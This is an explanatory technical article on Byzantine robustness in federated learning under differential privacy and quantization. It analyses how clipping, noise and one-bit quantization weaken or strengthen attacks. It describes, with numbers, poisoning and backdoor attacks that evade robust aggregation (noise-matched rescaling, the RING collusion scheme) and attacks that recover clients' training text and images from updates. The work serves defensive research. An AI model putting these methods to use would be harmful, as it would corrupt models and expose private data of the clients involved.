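# Byzantine robustness in federated learning with differential privacy and quantized updates

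## Federated averaging, Byzantine clients, differential privacy and quantization

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model for another round.

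Some clients may send false changes, through malice or malfunction. The changes can also reveal the data used to compute them, so many systems add random noise to obtain differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn. Each change contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, which is a lot to send over a phone's connection, so many systems round each number to a few bits. The noise and rounding alter the numbers that a server would inspect for signs of an attack, so it makes little sense to study robustness, privacy and compression separately.

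### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Write w for the global model, a list of d numbers, one per parameter. At the start of a round the server picks M clients at random and sends each of them w. Client m then runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of its own examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a short step the opposite way, and repeats this over one or more passes through its data. It ends with a local model wₘ. Its update is the difference uₘ = wₘ − w, and the server computes

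w ← w + (1/M)(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M).

The next round starts from the new w. In the original algorithm, the server weights each client by its share of the data. If all datasets are the same size, every weight is 1/M, as in the formula. The weighted version also lets a dishonest client misreport the size of its dataset, because the client's report is the server's only source for that number.

If each client takes a single step on all its data, the update is the gradient times a constant, and the procedure is called FedSGD. Much of the theory covers this simpler case. Clients do more local work in FedAvg, which reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronized gradient descent. They also found that a common starting point matters. Averaging two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters gave a bad model, while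 averaging two that had started from the same parameters gave a model better than either. They left clients that send corrupted updates out of scope.

### Byzantine clients

In distributed computing, a Byzantine failure is arbitrary behaviour by one of the machines. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applies a strict form of this idea to gradient descent. It assumes that the server is reliable and that a proportion β of the M clients is Byzantine. Byzantine clients can send any vector, know the server's rule for combining updates and what the honest clients are sending, and can act together. Stalled processes and biased data samples also count as Byzantine failures, so a Byzantine client need not be malicious.

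A Byzantine client that knows the other clients' updates can set the average to any value it chooses. Suppose the model has one parameter, two honest clients send 0.2 and 0.4, and a third client wants the average to be −5. It sends 3 × (−5) − 0.2 − 0.4 = −15.6, and the server computes (0.2 + 0.4 − 15.6)/3 = −5. With M clients and any target v, the Byzantine client sends M·v minus the sum of the other updates, coordinate by coordinate. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack works against every fixed weighted sum whose weights are all nonzero, so choosing different weights does not prevent it. An attacker who cannot see the other updates will miss the exact target but can still move the model arbitrarily far by sending a large enough number. Simpler attacks also work, such as sign-flipping, in which a client sends the negative of its honest update.

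The server therefore has to bound what a single client can send, or combine the updates by some rule other than a weighted sum.

### What an update reveals

Privacy involves a different adversary from Byzantine robustness. The survey *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes active, Byzantine participants from passive ones, often called honest-but-curious, who follow the protocol but try to learn other people's data from what they receive. A footnote in the original federated averaging paper had already warned that if a model takes word counts as input, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

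In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed that an ordinary client can go much further with language models and recover the exact text that other clients trained on. The client receives the model before and after a round, computes the average gradient from the difference, and subtracts its own contribution to get the average gradient of the other clients. Certain rows of that gradient are non-zero only for the tokens (words or fragments of words) that occurred in the other clients' text. The malicious client builds candidate sentences from those tokens, computes the gradient each would have produced, and keeps those whose gradient appears in the average at a consistent scale. It then subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has found, which exposes fainter ones, and repeats the search.

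When four other clients each trained on 32 short sentences from film reviews, the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, 51 in the first pass and 49 after subtraction. Shrikanth and colleagues report recovery of up to 80.2 per cent for aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, where earlier methods recovered no sentence exactly. In a smaller test, the attack recovered all 32 e-mail texts, each at most 48 tokens long. It works fully only on language models with a "parallel-residual" architecture, and recovery falls towards zero as the aggregate grows. The abstract claims 100 per cent precision, but precision fell to 80 and then 66.7 per cent on longer e-mail texts.

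In their tests of defences, clipping, which scales an update down to a maximum length, had no effect, and the attacker still recovered 100 sentences. This is expected, because clipping doesn't change an update's direction and the attacker estimates the scale anyway. Gaussian noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested, but they measured the noise by its standard deviation and did not establish what formal privacy guarantee is enough.

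The risk that an attacker can reconstruct training images from updates depends heavily on the model. Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried to reconstruct photographs from the updates of five modern image networks at normal resolution, and only one yielded partial pictures with recognizable structure. But when a network's first layer connects every input to every neuron, an image can be recovered exactly if it is the only one in its batch to activate a given neuron in that layer. Dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used this to recover nearly whole batches from single-step updates. Even an uncertain risk can affect whether a project continues.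 Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers predicted readmissions after heart failure; the data-protection authority judged that model weights might expose patient information, and the project was not extended.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces guesses about particular attacks with a condition on the procedure that releases a result. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

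Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of anything an observer sees. Adding or removing that data can multiply the probability by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8. The term δ lets the probability exceed this bound by a small amount, and it should be far below one divided by the number of people.

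How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's data can change the released quantity, measured here as ordinary Euclidean length. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

to every coordinate is enough when ε is below 1. For δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.5 this gives σ ≈ 9.7Δ.

An update can have any length, so its sensitivity is unbounded unless the client clips it. Given a bound C, the client replaces uₘ with uₘ · min(1, C/‖uₘ‖), where ‖uₘ‖ is the update's length. Updates shorter than C stay the same. With C = 1, for example, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Replacing one clipped update with another changes the sum of all updates by at most 2C.

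The amount of noise in the averaged update depends heavily on who adds it. In central differential privacy, a trusted server collects the clipped updates and adds noise once, to the aggregate. In local differential privacy, each of the M clients randomizes its own update before sending it, so it need not trust the server. For the same ε and δ, each addition requires noise of size σ. After division by M, the average carries noise of size σ/M in the central case and σ/√M in the local case.

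McMahan and colleagues trained a network with 1,663,370 parameters. For a network of that size, at ε = 0.5 per round and the δ above, the noise on one client's message would be about 25,000 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows. Averaging over 10,000 clients reduces that to about 250 times under local privacy and 2.5 times under central privacy. Training can survive noise somewhat longer than the signal, because noise points in random directions and partly cancels over the rounds. But no one can claim that it would survive a factor of 250 without changing something else, such as ε or the number of parameters sent.

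Two systems with ε = 1 may offer very different protection, depending on whether the guarantee covers records or clients. Record-level privacy hides whether one example, such as a photograph, was in a client's dataset, while client-level privacy hides the client's entire dataset. Clipping the whole update gives client-level protection, which also covers every record because no record can change the clipped update by more than the whole dataset can. To get only record-level protection, a client typically clips the gradient of each example during local training and adds noise there. This gives a weaker guarantee for the client as a whole. A procedure with ε = 0.1 per record guarantees only ε = 10 for a client with 100 records, and δ grows as well.

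Training takes many rounds, and each one leaks a little more. Basic composition adds up the losses: T rounds at (ε, δ) give (Tε, Tδ) in total. Advanced composition gives a bound that is often smaller. For any δ′ > 0, the total privacy loss is at most

ε · √(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1),

with a total δ of Tδ + δ′. For 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, basic composition gives 10 and advanced composition about 5.9. At ε = 1 per round the order reverses: 100 by simple addition, about 220 by the "advanced" formula. Modern accounting methods get tighter totals, and random selection of clients can lower them further if the selection stays hidden, but a per-round ε on its own still says little about the protection left after a full training run.

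Processing an output that is already differentially private cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as the processing does not use the original data again. A client can therefore round its noisy update to any precision without increasing ε.

### Quantization

Clients round their updates to save upload bandwidth, which McMahan and colleagues expected to be 1 megabyte per second or less. Their network has 1,663,370 parameters, so an update at the usual 32 bits per number takes about 6.7 megabytes. Using one bit per number reduces this 32-fold, to about 0.2 megabytes. For a model with a billion parameters, the same reduction would cut the upload time at 1 megabyte per second from more than an hour to about two minutes.

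Rounding every number to the nearest level would introduce systematic errors. If all clients hold 0.2 and the levels are 0 and 0.5, they all send 0, and averaging cannot recover 0.2. Stochastic rounding avoids this. It rounds a number x between two neighbouring levels a and b to b with probability (x − a)/(b − a) and to a otherwise, so the expected value is exactly x. With levels 0 and 0.5, the number 0.3 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Sixteen levels require four bits per number, one eighth of the 32 bits used without quantization.

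One-bit quantization keeps only the levels −B and B. The client sends B with probability (1 + x/B)/2 and −B otherwise. For B = 1 and x = 0.3, it sends +1 in 65 per cent of cases and −1 in the rest. The expected value is still x, but the variance is 0.91, compared with 0.06 for the finer levels. Averaging over many clients greatly reduces the error, and the average of 100 such messages has a standard error of about 0.1. A client can also send the sign of x without any randomness. This is simpler but permanently discards the magnitude of x, and the server then usually takes a majority vote in each coordinate.

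### Robust aggregation and heterogeneous data

Robust aggregation protects against Byzantine clients by replacing the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of false updates can move the result. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the M values in each coordinate and keeps the middle one. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the coordinate-wise trimmed mean as the average of the values left after removing an equal share of the largest and smallest, where the share removed at each end is at least β. Both rules return 0.2 for the values 0.2, 0.4 and −15.6.

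The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all M updates. The ordinary average minimizes the sum of squared distances, so a distant update influences it far more.

Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the updates. If f = βM clients are Byzantine, the server sums each update's squared distances to its M − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest sum. The sum includes only near neighbours because otherwise one Byzantine client could send an extreme vector that shifts the centre of all the updates, and a second could place its own update at the new centre and be selected. Krum needs 2f + 2 < M, so it tolerates at most 48 Byzantine clients among 100. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, an extension that performs better in practice but had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz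 and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

None of these rules removes the attacker's influence entirely. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error of the trimmed mean as roughly β/√n + 1/√(nM), where n is the number of examples per client. Adding clients shrinks only the second term. The median's error has an additional 1/n term, but the median needs weaker assumptions.

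The theory also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which tends not to hold in federated learning. *Cronus* (2019) describes the intuition behind Krum as the idea that honest updates lie close to each other. But McMahan and colleagues treat differing datasets as a defining feature of the federated setting, because a phone holds the data of one particular user. For example, ten clients might train a keyboard model in which one parameter matters only for Welsh. Eight clients send values near 0, and two Welsh speakers send 1.0 and 1.2. The average is about 0.22, but the median and a trimmed mean that removes two values at each end are both near 0, and Krum, applied to this parameter alone, picks one of the eight. Under any of these three robust rules, the model does not learn Welsh, even though all ten clients are honest. A Byzantine client that sends −1.1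 would be about as far from the majority as the Welsh speakers are.

Krum's guarantee requires the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient to stay below the length of the true gradient divided by a factor that depends on M and f. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, that factor is about 21, so the distance must stay under 5 per cent of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the part of this distance that comes from random sampling, but not the part that comes from differences between clients' data. The condition also gets harder to meet late in training, when the true gradient becomes short.

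### From the client to the server

A client that uses local privacy and quantization trains its model, clips the update, adds noise, quantizes the result and sends it, in that order. Clipping has to come before the noise because the clipping bound C determines how much noise is necessary. Quantization comes after the noise because adding Gaussian noise to a rounded number would turn it back into one that needs many bits. Some methods merge the noise and quantization steps and flip bits at random. Under central privacy, the server adds the noise after aggregation instead of the client adding it.

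Clipping the earlier update (3, 4) with C = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the noise is (0.9, −1.1), much smaller than in the calculation above, the sum is (1.5, −0.3). The one-bit levels are −1 and 1, so the client clamps the sum to that range, which gives (1, −0.3). Stochastic rounding turns the first number into +1 with certainty and the second into −1 with probability 0.65. If the second does become −1, the client sends one bit for +1 and one for −1, and the second coordinate, originally +4, arrives with the wrong sign.

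The server receives such a string of d bits from every client. It cannot tell the magnitude of the original update, or whether a minus sign came from the data, the noise or the rounding. A Byzantine client can skip every step before the last and send any d bits, and the server will accept them as well-formed. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server sees only the combined result and not the individual strings.

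## Attacks, and what clipping and quantization leave of them

A Byzantine client can send any list of numbers, but most experiments use a small set of named attacks. In the table, u is the update the Byzantine client would have sent if honest, ū is the average of the honest updates, and f is the number of Byzantine clients.

| Attack | What each Byzantine client sends | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
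| Sign-flipping | −s·u, for some factor s > 0 | Its own data |
| Gaussian | Random numbers with a large standard deviation | Nothing |
| Zero-gradient | −1/f times the sum of the honest updates | The sum of the honest updates |
| Sample duplicating | A copy of one honest client's update | That client's update |
| Label flipping | An update trained on wrong labels | Its own data |
| A Little Is Enough | In each coordinate, ū minus z standard deviations of the honest updates | The mean and spread of the honest updates |
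| Inner-product manipulation | −z·ū, for some z > 0 | The mean of the honest updates |
| Backdoor | An update trained partly on examples with a hidden trigger and a false label | Its own data |

"Sign-flipping" refers to attacks of very different strength in different papers. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) reverses the update without scaling it (s = 1). *RSA* (2018) uses s = 4, and *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) uses s = 5. In *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019), "sign-flipping" means sending −3ū, which is inner-product manipulation.

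Gaussian attacks vary even more. The standard deviation per coordinate is 1 in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), 10 in the experiments of Lan and colleagues, 100 in *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (2020) and 10,000 in *RSA*. Kritharakis and colleagues add noise with a mean of 0.25 to the honest update instead of replacing the update. The mean shifts every parameter by a constant amount that adds up over many rounds, while the random deviations largely cancel.

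In the zero-gradient attack, the attackers make all the updates add up to zero, so federated averaging leaves the model unchanged. In sample duplicating, f attackers give one client's data the weight of f + 1 clients. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, that weight rises from 1 to 11 per cent, which skews the model unless all clients hold similar data.

Label flipping corrupts the training data but not the training procedure. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, Kritharakis and colleagues relabel class k as 9 − k. The client then trains as usual, so the format of its update doesn't reveal the attack, and the update's length usually reveals little.

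The A Little Is Enough attack keeps malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones. Suppose the honest values of one parameter have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the attackers shift the mean down by z = 1 standard deviation, they all send −0.2, which is an unremarkable value for a single update. They do this in every coordinate, all shifting in the same direction. A typical honest update also lies about one standard deviation per coordinate from the mean, so with z below 1 the attackers are closer to the centre than most honest clients, and a distance-based rule such as Krum tends to favour them. The attackers can estimate the mean and spread from their own honest updates, so they don't need to see anyone else's. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses a stronger version that searches for the most damaging multiple of the standard deviation.

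In inner-product manipulation, attackers try to make the aggregate's inner product with ū negative, so that the step increases the model's error. This takes a large z against plain averaging, but a small z can work better against a robust rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) writes the message as (1 − ζ)ū, and ζ = 1.1 gives −0.1ū, a vector near zero. If the honest clients' updates differ enough, this vector is closer to each of them than they are to one another. If Krum selects it, the model takes a small step backwards.

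A backdoor attacker wants the model to work normally except on inputs with a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants. Attackers can split the trigger among several clients, poison rare examples, or target a natural feature such as cars of a certain colour. They can also amplify their update to overwrite the global model, or concentrate it on parameters that honest clients seldom change.

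### Sign-flipping under plain averaging

Suppose all honest clients send the same update u and a proportion β of clients sends −s·u. The average is

(1 − β)u − sβu = (1 − β − sβ)u.

The average update reaches zero when the proportion of Byzantine clients is β = 1/(1 + s), which is 16.7 per cent for s = 5, 33.3 per cent for s = 2 and 50 per cent for s = 1. Training only slows down below that proportion, but above it the model gets worse every round. With s = 5 and 10 per cent Byzantine clients, the average is 0.4u, so federated averaging still moves in the right direction at 0.4 of its normal speed. With 20 per cent, the average is −0.2u.

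The zero-gradient attack exactly cancels the honest updates, so the average update is zero. If all honest clients send the same update u and a fraction β of clients are attackers, each attacker sends −((1 − β)/β)u. With 10 per cent attackers, this is the same as sign-flipping with a scale factor of s = 9.

In practice, averaging does worse than the calculation suggests. Lan and colleagues trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 100 clients that each held at most two classes. With 10 per cent Byzantine clients, federated averaging reached 49.4 per cent accuracy under sign-flipping with s = 5, 85.3 per cent under sample duplicating, and 10.4 per cent, about the level of guessing, under the zero-gradient attack. Uneven data probably explains part of the damage from sign-flipping. For example, if Byzantine clients hold more than a sixth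 of the data on trousers, the average update can make the model worse at recognising trousers even if it improves the model overall.

### The same attack after clipping

A Byzantine client can skip its own clipping, so the server has to clip the updates it receives. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a defence in which the server does this and then adds Gaussian noise to the aggregate.

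If the clipping bound C equals the length of u, then −5u and −500u both become −u. The average is

(1 − β)u − βu = (1 − 2β)u,

which is 0.8u with 10 per cent Byzantine clients. The break-even point rises to 50 per cent for every s of at least 1.

This is the best case for the defender. Let r be the length of the honest average, after clipping, divided by C. It can be far below 1 for two reasons. The bound may be loose, which is likely late in training if C stays fixed while honest updates get shorter. Or the honest clients have different data, so their updates partly cancel. Colluding attackers can avoid such cancellation by all sending the same vector of length C, pointed directly against the honest average. They contribute βC against (1 − β)rC from the honest clients, so they reverse the average once

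β > r/(1 + r).

That is 50 per cent for r = 1, but 23 per cent for r = 0.3 and 9 per cent for r = 0.1. Independent sign-flippers gain less from disagreement, because each reverses its own update and the reversed updates also partly cancel.

The zero-gradient attack can pass through clipping unchanged. With r = 0.3 and 25 per cent Byzantine clients, each attacker sends −3ū, which has length 0.9C. This is below the bound C, so the server doesn't shorten it, the updates average to zero, and the model doesn't change. A tighter bound would help, but it would also cut more from honest updates. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* still described it as unclear how to choose the bound for a given model and proportion of malicious devices.

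### The same attack after one-bit quantization

If clients send only the sign of each number, −5u and −u become the same message, so a sign-flipping client casts one wrong vote per parameter, whatever the scaling factor s. If 10 of 100 clients flip their signs and the honest clients agree, every parameter gets 90 correct votes and 10 wrong ones. The average of the signs shrinks to 0.8 of its normal size, as with clipping, and the majority vote does not change. Stochastic one-bit quantization removes less of the attack, because scaling up the flipped update makes the wrong bit more likely, until it is certain.

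Clipping and sign quantization each remove nearly all of the Gaussian attack's effect. For a network with 1,663,370 parameters, random numbers with a standard deviation of 10 make a message with a norm of about 12,900. Clipping reduces the norm to C and leaves the direction random, so ten of these messages among 100 add only about 0.03C to the average. If the messages are reduced to signs, each one casts a random vote on every parameter, and ten random votes typically shift the count by about three.

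Signs can also help an attacker, because they give a tiny honest value the same weight as a large one. For the earlier parameter, with honest mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, 37 per cent of the honest clients have a negative value if the values are normally distributed. If 20 per cent of all clients are Byzantine and send −0.2, as in A Little Is Enough, the negative votes come to 0.8 × 37 + 20 = 49.6 per cent, almost a tie. The plain average would be 0.04, which is small but has the right sign.

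Collusion also affects how much damage an attack does. Lan and colleagues combined deterministic signs with a majority vote on Fashion-MNIST, again with 10 per cent Byzantine clients. Accuracy was 76.5 per cent under the Gaussian attack, 67.1 under sign-flipping, 59.5 under sample duplicating and 42.3 under the zero-gradient attack, although an attacker has one vote per parameter in each case. The zero-gradient attack probably does more damage than sign-flipping because its attackers all vote against the honest average, while each sign-flipper votes against the update from its own two classes.

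Clipping and sign quantization remove most of the effect of Gaussian noise, enlarged sign-flipping and amplified backdoors, because these attacks depend on updates with large norms. They do little against label flipping, sample duplicating, A Little Is Enough or inner-product manipulation with a small z, whose updates have norms no larger than honest ones. They partly weaken the zero-gradient attack by removing any excess norm it relies on, but the attackers can still coordinate.

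### Byzantine clients need not add noise

Under local differential privacy, an honest client adds noise to protect its data, but a Byzantine client has no reason to and can send exactly the message it wants. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who train to increase the model's error and can skip both clipping and noise. They point out that the damage may be hard to repair because the server can't readily ask honest clients to train again once they have used up their privacy budgets.

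One of the protocols they attacked, LDP-FL, combines privacy with one-bit quantization. Each parameter has a permitted range from c − r to c + r, where r is now half the width of that range. The client may send only two values,

c ± r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

When updates are quantized to two values, an honest client chooses between them by stochastic rounding. An attacker also has to send one of the two, because the server would detect any other value, but it can pick the harmful one every time.

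The permitted values lie outside the honest range, and a stricter privacy setting moves them further out. They are 2.16r from the centre at ε = 1 per parameter and 20r away at ε = 0.1. If all honest clients hold the most extreme value in the honest range, an attacker who always sends the opposite message has the effect of sign-flipping with s = 2.16 or s = 20. The break-even proportion of attackers therefore falls from 32 per cent at ε = 1 to 4.8 per cent at ε = 0.1. Quantization still limits what an attacker can send, but the randomness required for privacy makes that limit much looser.

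### Attacks that use the spread of the noise

Gaussian noise gives the attacker a further advantage. Qi, Wang and Huang tested this in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) with a backdoor attack on image classifiers. They divided the data unevenly among 100 clients, 15 of them malicious, and honest clients clipped their gradients and added noise before sending them. The table gives the share of triggered images that the model classified as the attacker wanted, with accuracy on ordinary images in parentheses. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FEMNIST handwritten characters and CIFAR-10 small photographs.

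| Setting | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 99.8% (98.9%) | 100% (84.5%) | 96.4% (68.4%) |
| All clients add noise | 14.5% (97.8%) | 3.1% (78.1%) | 16.8% (45.1%) |
| Attackers skip the noise | 17.1% (97.9%) | 2.4% (78.3%) | 53.6% (47.5%) |
| Attackers skip the noise and rescale | 99.8% (91.5%) | 98.2% (50.0%) | 100% (10.0%) |

Noise suppressed the ordinary backdoor. Attackers who skipped the noise gained little, except on CIFAR-10, because the other 85 per cent of clients still added theirs. Skipping it reduced the noise in the average by only about 8 per cent, to √0.85 of its full level.

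Rescaling works far better, because noise makes an honest message much longer than the clipped gradient inside it. The attacker estimates the length of an honest message and scales up its own noise-free gradient to match, by a factor of about 100 in these experiments. The server can't reject the attacker's message for its length, because honest messages are just as long. In the earlier sign-flipping calculation, s = 100 would let just 1 per cent of the clients reverse the average.

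The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive than it looks because the attack broke the model instead of planting a hidden backdoor. An accuracy of 10 per cent means that the model put every image in the same class, and a model that always gives the attacker's label automatically has an attack success rate of 100 per cent. The MNIST attack comes closest to a backdoor that users might not notice.

Existing robust rules mostly failed. On FEMNIST, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against Krum, and ordinary accuracy fell to 5 per cent. The coordinate-wise median did best on MNIST, with 18.4 per cent attack success, but on FEMNIST the attack succeeded 61.6 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues explain that the noise scatters the honest messages, while the attackers' noise-free messages stay close together. A rule that favours the densest group of messages therefore favours the attackers'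 messages.

Their own defence, Robust-DPFL, averages all the numbers in each message. Independent noise averages to almost zero, but a stretched gradient usually has an average further from zero. The server sorts the messages into two groups by the size of this average and discards the group with the larger values. Attack success fell to 0.4 per cent on MNIST, 2.5 per cent on FEMNIST and 1.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, with accuracy within about three percentage points of that achieved by excluding exactly the malicious clients. But the test uses only one number per message, so an attacker who knows about it can subtract the average from every coordinate. This makes the new average zero and often barely changes the direction of a gradient with millions of coordinates.

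*DP-Poison* (2025), published in ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security, also describes an attack that hides malicious updates in the spread created by privacy noise.

Li and colleagues found that attackers who skip the noise without other disguise are easier to detect, while those who add it escape detection but weaken their own backdoor. This is compatible with the results of Qi and colleagues, whose successful attackers also matched the length of honest messages. Li and colleagues then built RING, an attack that avoids this trade-off by having attackers collude. In the simplest version, one attacker adds noise to a poisoned update and another subtracts the same noise from the same update. Each message looks noisy, but the noise cancels when they are added. Against six defences, RING succeeded in 90.3 per cent of cases on average, under what Li and colleagues call a moderate privacy budget.

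### False updates as a way to see other clients' data

A Byzantine client may also be more interested in the training data than in the model. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin et al., 2025) describes a single client that sends false updates to reconstruct other clients' images. The client doesn't collude and can't see anyone else's update.

Like the attacker of Shrikanth and colleagues, the client gets the aggregated gradient from the change in the global model. It then generates candidate images with a pretrained network, computes their gradients, and adjusts the images until those gradients match the observed one. Since it doesn't know how the server combines updates, it tries several rules, including averaging, an approximate median and selecting a single update. It then sends a poisoned update, such as a flipped one, to slow down training, because images are generally easier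 to reconstruct from the gradients of a poorly trained model.

Yue and colleagues support this with an upper limit on the reconstruction error that increases as training reduces the model's loss. An upper limit can't show that the actual error falls when training stalls, so their claim depends on experiments with ten clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Sign-flipping, Gaussian messages and a backdoor all gave lower reconstruction error than passive listening. Sign-flipping tended to give the lowest, and also cut test accuracy on MNIST from 81.4 to 48.1 per cent.

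The gain in image quality was modest where they reported exact figures. After ten rounds, a client that used a backdoor had 1 to 11 per cent less error than a passive one, depending on the dataset and the model's starting parameters. The images were also small and simple, unlike the photographs that Valadi and colleagues mostly failed to reconstruct.

When the attacker only listened, robust aggregation tended to make reconstruction easier, lowering the reconstruction error. This can happen with Krum because the server selects a single update, so the change in the global model is exactly that client's update, no longer hidden by averaging. Results under sign-flipping were mixed. The median raised the reconstruction error on Fashion-MNIST, while DnC, a rule that looks for outliers along the main direction of variation, could lower it even though it improved accuracy.

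Local privacy noise had a similar double effect. In the first 20 rounds, stronger noise could lower reconstruction error, apparently because it held back training, but later it made reconstruction harder. The lower error is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, because the experiments measured average error per pixel, which an attacker can reduce by producing a typical shoe or digit without recovering anyone's particular image.

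*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) describes a related attack for membership inference, or finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker sends updates that point as far from the honest ones as possible while still passing robust filters.

Clipping is unlikely to stop these attacks, because a short update in the wrong direction can still slow training, and the attacker reads the data from the global model, not from its own update. Yue and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, sign-based training that combines quantization, local privacy and robust aggregation, but they did not test it.

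## How privacy noise helps and hinders robustness

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, privacy noise suppressed an ordinary backdoor but helped hide attackers who rescaled their messages. In theory, too, noise can help or hinder robustness, depending largely on who adds it. If a trusted server clips every update and adds noise to the aggregate, differential privacy limits what a few Byzantine clients can do. If each client adds noise to its own update, the server has to find the false updates among honest ones that the noise has spread apart.

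### The limit on a few false clients

Under client-level central privacy, replacing one client's dataset changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring δ. The proof relies only on the server clipping each update to length C, so the bound also holds when a client sends a false update. Replacing k clients one after another multiplies the factors, giving a bound of e^(kε).

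Suppose that training without attackers would produce a model with a certain backdoor 0.1 per cent of the time. With k = 3 Byzantine clients and ε = 1, the factor is e³ ≈ 20, so the attackers can raise this to at most 2 per cent. With a single Byzantine client and ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent and provides no guarantee. At ε = 1, the bound exceeds 100 per cent once there are seven Byzantine clients.

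The ε in this calculation is the total privacy loss over all rounds, and few systems keep it as low as 1. If 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, ε would have to be below 0.07 to keep the factor under 2. The δ term also grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 11 for three clients at ε = 1.

Local differential privacy does not limit a Byzantine client's effect on the model, because the client can skip adding noise and the guarantee holds only for clients that follow the private procedure.

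### Certified predictions

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned the e^(kε) bound into a certificate for individual predictions. Private training is random, so they consider the model's average confidence over many possible training runs. Let p₁ be this average for the most likely class and p₂ for the runner-up. In the worst case, k Byzantine clients divide p₁ by e^(kε) and multiply p₂ by the same factor. Ignoring δ again, the predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

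k < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε).

For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this certifies the prediction against one Byzantine client at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence. If the confidences at ε = 0.1 are 0.55 and 0.45, the certificate again covers only one client. Both weak and very strong privacy therefore give poor certificates, and the best ε lies between them.

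Xie and colleagues found that the best ε was about 0.63 for a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, trained by 200 clients with 20 taking part in each round. The model classified 97 per cent of clean images correctly, but only the strongest certificates covered about four Byzantine clients, or 2 per cent of the total. For a model that distinguishes airplanes from birds, the best ε was about 0.15. The certificates also covered fewer Byzantine clients when honest clients had more varied data, because the model's predictions were less confident.

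Part of the limit comes from δ, which they set to 0.0029. At ε = 0.63, their full formula gives at most about 4.5 clients, even when the model is completely confident in the right class. This δ is also large for privacy purposes, at more than 1/(2n), where n is the number of clients.

The certificates also require a large privacy budget. Estimating the average confidences took 1,000 models trained on the same data, and their privacy losses add up to a total ε of about 630 under basic composition. A service that answered with the average of all 1,000 models would keep its robustness certificate but have practically no privacy guarantee.

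They also limit how far an attack can lower the attacker's loss, such as the model's average loss on images that carry a backdoor trigger and the attacker's label. If δ is negligible, k Byzantine clients can reduce this loss to no less than e^(−kε) times its value without an attack. At ε = 1, cutting the loss to a tenth takes at least three clients. The bound improves steadily as ε falls, if the loss without an attack stays the same.

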